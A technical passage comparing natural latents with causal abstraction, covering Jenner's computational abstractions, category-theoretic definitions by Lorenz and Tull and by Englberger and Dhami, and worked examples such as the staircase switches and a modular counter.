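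Taking locality as given avoids the circularity in some systems. It works well for a gas but not for the staircase, because the switches are on different floors. Dividing the system by place gives three separate parts, which have no exact natural latent. In a neural network, the layers provide a natural order, but the neurons within a layer have no obvious neighbours.

A hierarchy like the one for the weather stations could also supply the parts. The reader who raised the dog example suggested starting with molecules as abstractions over atoms, so that each level provides the sizes and groupings the next one needs. They admitted that the idea doesn't quite work yet, and the lowest level would still need some initial division.

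A modeller could also apply a bijective translation before dividing the system. Replacing B and T with P and T loses no information, and P and the lamp are then separate variables that always agree. Unscrambling the displays has the same benefit. Choosing the translation is difficult because unrestricted translations can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Even linear translations can greatly increase redundancy. In the two-particle example, the variables X₁ and X₁ + 0.01X₂ describe the system completely and share about 7.9 bits, compared with 1.2 for the positions. A search for the most redundant description would shrink the factor 0.01 indefinitely. A search for the smallest errors would lead to the centre of mass and the separation, for which a constant is a perfect natural latent but explains nothing.

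If the high-level variables have already been measured, we can use their values to find the clusters. Massidda and colleagues use a small dataset that records both levels together to learn τ, and with it the low-level variables on which each high-level variable depends. They then use the high-level model to rule out many causal paths between low-level variables. In simulations, this makes learning the low-level graph much faster. They also prove that, in the linear case, if one high-level variable directly affects another, every low-level variable in the first cluster must have a path to some variable in the second that passes only through variables τ ignores. So a cluster is wrong if only some of its members have such a path. The method requires some high-level measurements, so it doesn't discover high-level variables from low-level data alone.

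The most ambitious option is to search for the clusters and latents together. Wentworth argues that defining each in terms of the other isn't viciously circular. A clustering algorithm, for instance, assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and computes each centre from the points assigned to it. This gives two different equations with two unknowns, which usually have a small number of separate solutions. Wentworth thinks abstractions such as "dog" work similarly.

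For the staircase, this kind of search has three equally good solutions, because each of the three ways of dividing the three variables into two parts has an exact natural latent of 1 bit. More data can't distinguish between these solutions, because each of the three bits is the parity of the other two, and the observed distribution is symmetric in them. The search would also require a lot of computation for larger systems, since there are more than 500 million ways to divide just 30 variables into two parts.

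Simple experiments do determine which variables belong together. Flipping either switch changes the lamp but not the other switch, and unscrewing the bulb moves neither switch. These results identify the lamp as the effect and the switches as its joint causes, so the switches belong in one part and the lamp in the other. Redundancy can identify the parity as the summary of the switches only after interventions have established these parts.

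## Formal frameworks that could hold both theories

Proving a theorem about both natural latents and causal abstraction requires a language that can express both sets of conditions. Causal consistency compares two routes to the same high-level result, and similar comparisons occur in many areas of mathematics and computer science. Several researchers have used this similarity to define a more general kind of abstraction that includes causal abstraction as one case.

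### Abstractions of computations

Erik Jenner, who wrote the critique of natural abstractions with Chan and Lang, looked for a theory of how to describe a computation while leaving out irrelevant details. Jenner (2023), in *Research agenda*, hoped that such a theory would help to automate the interpretation of neural networks. In his framework, a computation has a set of memory states and a function f that carries out one step. An abstraction is a function a that takes each memory state m to an abstract state. There must also be a function g that imitates the step on abstract states:

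a(f(m)) = g(a(m)) for every memory state m.

The two routes must give the same result, so mathematicians say that the diagram of these functions commutes.

For example, suppose a counter runs from 00 to 99, adding 3 at every step and wrapping around. Its last digit is an abstraction because it determines the last digit at the next step. The first digit is not an abstraction, since 14 and 18 both start with 1 but lead to 17 and 21.

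The full memory state always meets the condition, and so does a single abstract state that never changes. Jenner therefore wanted an abstraction to be as small as possible and to help predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about. He acknowledged that these goals were vague and hid much of the difficulty.

Jenner later added a note to the post reporting that a unique smallest abstraction always exists. Suppose someone using the counter always needs to know whether its number is even. We can merge two memory states if they will agree on this after any number of further steps, which leaves two abstract states. If someone needs the first digit instead, we can't merge any states, because any two numbers will eventually differ in their first digit, so the smallest abstraction is the entire counter. Jenner had expected exact consistency to lead to this outcome often, and he didn't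 consider the result important progress.

His diagram has the same form as the one in causal abstraction, where the steps are interventions. He was less sure how it relates to Wentworth's work, because a fully known deterministic computation has no noise to wipe out details. For instance, if the counter starts at a random number, the number at any step determines the number at every other step, so the natural latent between two steps is the entire number. If each step also adds a random multiple of 10, with 0, 10, …, 90 equally likely, the noise erases the first digit in a single step, and the last digit becomes an exact natural latent between successive numbers. The last digit also still meets Jenner's condition.

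Jenner had been working on the agenda for about two months when he published it, and the post contains no theorems or experiments. He planned to allow for approximate consistency and for abstractions that combine several low-level steps into one. The only later progress recorded in the post is the result about smallest abstractions. He also thought he might end up with a view closer to mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a network produces an answer by its usual mechanism.

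### Causal models as wiring diagrams

Other researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes that one can chain together. A category has objects and arrows between them, and an arrow from A to B followed by an arrow from B to C gives an arrow from A to C. For causal models with finitely many values, the objects are sets of values and the arrows are channels. A channel is a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. To chain two channels, k and then h, one sums over the values in between:

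(h ∘ k)(z | x) = Σ h(z | y) k(y | x).

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull draw each variable as a wire and each channel as a box. Boxes side by side act independently. A wire can branch, which copies its value, or stop, which discards it. A Markov category is a category that has these operations and obeys a few rules about them.

A causal graph then becomes a wiring diagram with one box for each variable's mechanism. A model is a functor that assigns a set of values to each wire and a channel to each box, preserving chaining and copying. Intervening on a variable means removing its box and feeding a chosen value into the loose wire.

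An abstraction between two models is a family of maps τ, one for each high-level variable. For every high-level arrow from A to B, the maps must satisfy

τ(B) ∘ low = high ∘ τ(A),

where "low" and "high" are the channels from A to B in the two models. Category theorists call such a family a natural transformation, which *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes as "a consistent system of arrows". The insurance example fails this condition, because the left-hand side depends on which cheap plan a customer has, while the right-hand side depends only on "cheap".

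### What Englberger and Dhami prove

Englberger and Dhami define a causal abstraction as a natural transformation in which every map τ is deterministic. They claim that this is equivalent to agreement on all interventional distributions, where the low-level and high-level models assign the same probabilities to high-level outcomes after every intervention. If so, a modeller only has to check each mechanism. Ten binary high-level variables would then need ten checks, rather than 59,049 checks covering every way to set some variables and leave the others alone.

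They also describe which high-level graphs are possible. A modeller may merge variables, or delete a variable and connect its parents directly to its children, but may not delete a variable with arrows to two others, because it could be a common cause of both.

This rule casts doubt on one direction of the claimed equivalence. Suppose a low-level variable U consists of two independent fair bits, A copies the first bit, and B copies the second. A high-level model that treats A and B as independent coin flips correctly predicts the effect of every intervention. But U has arrows to both A and B, so the rule forbids deleting U, and the high-level model doesn't count as an abstraction. Lorenz and Tull state that the definition needs a correction, and that the corrected version covers only a special case of constructive abstraction, which they call mechanism-level abstraction. In this case, no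 low-level mechanism may contribute to two high-level mechanisms. They note that mechanism-level abstraction can be defined without mentioning interventions, and that it includes the main examples from Beckers and Halpern.

Englberger and Dhami also prove that a modeller can apply the do-calculus to the high-level graph and get results that are valid for the low-level system, even with hidden common causes. The do-calculus is a set of three rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a causal graph and observational data. Other researchers had proved this result for graphs made by merging variables, and the new theorem also allows variables to be deleted. In a joint theory, a modeller could use the theorem to draw causal conclusions from observational data, but would still have to supply the graph.

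Englberger and Dhami also reverse the direction of the natural transformation to define what they call an effect-focused abstraction. It merges values of a variable that respond to their causes in the same way, whereas the usual definition merges values that have the same effects. The merged value must therefore keep all the information the original contains about the causes in the high-level model.

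Their example is an election in which voters start with different opinions but respond equally to advertisements. In a version with invented numbers, an advertisement raises one voter's chance of voting yes from 50% to 75% and another's from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds for both. If exactly one votes yes, the probability that it is the first voter is 75%, with or without the advertisement. The total number of yes votes therefore contains all the information the two votes give about the advertisement.

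Englberger and Dhami don't mention natural latents, but their reversed definition nearly meets the conditions for one. The total mediates between the votes and the advertisement, and the votes determine the total. Only the last condition fails, because the advertisement doesn't determine how people vote. Wentworth's medical sensor needed a repair for a similar reason. The average of the readings didn't preserve all their evidence about the patient.

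### Abstraction relative to a set of queries

Lorenz and Tull attach a list of queries to each model. A query is a process someone wants to compute with the model, such as the distribution of all variables after an intervention on one of them. An abstraction must match each high-level query with at least one low-level query, and each matched pair must give the same result after translation between the levels. Different lists give different definitions of abstraction from the literature. For example, if the queries are interventions on any set of high-level variables, the definition is constructive abstraction.

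Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions for matching queries between levels. In an upward abstraction, a partial map, such as the intervention map ω, takes low-level queries to high-level ones, so many low-level queries can share a high-level counterpart. In a downward abstraction, each high-level query specifies which variable to set but leaves the value open, and it has one low-level counterpart. They consider the downward kind more fundamental, although the literature has mostly used the upward kind.

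Whether an abstraction passes can depend on the list of queries. In the three-cluster example, each cluster has a signal bit, copied from the previous cluster, and an independent noise bit. The table compares four maps.

| What the map keeps | Consistent for interventions | Consistent for counterfactuals | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal in every cluster | yes | yes | yes |
| Both bits in every cluster | yes | yes | no |
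| Whether the two bits in each cluster differ | yes | no | no |
| The noise in the first cluster and the signal in the others | no | no | no |

The third map fails on counterfactual queries, which compare two runs with the same noise. For example, one run can set both bits of the first cluster to 0 while the other sets both to 1. The two bits equal each other within each run, so both settings are the same high-level intervention, and the high-level model predicts the same result for the second cluster. But the second cluster's signal changes between runs while its noise stays the same, so the actual results always differ.

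In his early definition, Wentworth also judged an abstract model by a set of queries, but his queries included questions about evidence. The general definition from Lorenz and Tull allows these. If one added the query "what do the readings imply about the patient?" to the sensor model, the model with only an average would fail and the repaired model would pass.

Both definitions become weak if the list of queries is short. Lorenz and Tull observe that matching the overall inputs and outputs of two models doesn't relate their inner variables, so a modeller needs further queries to interpret those variables. Unlike Wentworth, they don't require an abstract model to discard whatever the queries don't need, and they don't look for information that many queries share. They offer a common language for the existing definitions without trying to settle which one to use, and they note in *Causal and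 Compositional Abstraction (Extended Abstract)* that the field has no consensus on this.

### Mediation and redundancy as diagrams

The conditions for a natural latent involve conditional independence and functions, and Markov categories can express both. For conditional independence, Englberger and Dhami rely on a theorem by Tobias Fritz and Andreas Klingler that relates the independences a causal graph implies to its wiring diagram. The graph implies that two variables are independent given a third exactly when cutting the third variable's wire disconnects the other two.

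For functions, Lorenz and Tull give the standard test. A channel f is deterministic if running it and copying the output is the same as copying the input and running f on each copy:

copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy,

where ⊗ means "side by side". A device that copies a bit with a 10% chance of error fails this test. Two copies of one output always agree, but two separate runs agree only 82% of the time.

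Neither account covers natural latents, so the next two equations are a reconstruction. Let J be the joint distribution of two parts, X₁ and X₂, and let L be the distribution of the latent Λ over the values that occur. An exact natural latent requires channels g₁ and g₂ that generate the parts from Λ, and deterministic channels f₁ and f₂ that recover Λ from the parts:

- Mediation: J = (g₁ ⊗ g₂) ∘ copy ∘ L.
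- Redundancy: (f₁ ⊗ f₂) ∘ J = copy ∘ L.

In the example of the two colleagues who live in the same city, the first equation describes drawing a city, copying it, and independently picking an address in that city for each colleague. The second describes reading the city from each address, which gives two identical copies of the city. If all variables have finitely many values, the two equations are equivalent to the original conditions, except that f₁ and f₂ may use different names for the values of Λ.

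Both equations require copying, but the general definition of abstraction doesn't. Lorenz and Tull extend their definition to quantum circuits, where a general copying operation is physically impossible, so the natural latent equations don't carry over to them in this form.

### Errors, selection and the missing theorem

The equations above either hold or fail, but real natural latents are approximate. The errors that Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits can also be expressed in the diagrams. The mediation error is already a KL divergence between two distributions, and the redundancy error, H(Λ | X₁), can be written as one. If a channel draws Λ from its distribution given X₁, then H(Λ | X₁) equals the KL divergence between the distribution produced by copying one draw and the distribution produced by making two separate draws.

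We would also need rules for how such errors add up when we combine channels or replace a mechanism. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate abstraction to future work, as an extension Jenner had also planned three years earlier. They cite 2021 work by Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald on how error bounds behave when one abstraction follows another. To be useful here, these bounds would have to start from mediation and redundancy errors in bits.

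The categorical accounts don't select an abstraction either, since both trivial cases that Jenner wanted to exclude pass any list of queries. Natural latents give a way to select one, since an exact natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Category theorists often define objects by such properties, so they could probably express this principle in their own terms. But its proof uses the fact that a variable independent of itself must be constant, which is true of ordinary probabilities but may not follow from the rules of a Markov category alone.

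The two theories are closest when one part causes the other and the two have no hidden common cause. The counter with random multiples of 10 is one such system, with the current number as X, the next number as D and the last digit as the latent. Mediation means that the last digit of X alone determines the probabilities for D, which is the condition for an abstraction that reduces X to its last digit and leaves D unchanged. Redundancy means that the last digit of D also reveals the latent, which gives a second abstraction that reduces both numbers to their last digits and has "add 3" as its high-level step. The natural latent conditions are then two cases of the same commuting diagram, at least for the values of X that occur.

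The two colleagues' addresses have no such diagram, because neither address causes the other. Their city satisfies both natural latent equations, but the equations describe only the distribution without interventions, which is one query among many. Lorenz and Tull's framework can also express the query of whether one colleague would follow if the other moved, but it has no theorem that derives the answer from mediation and redundancy.
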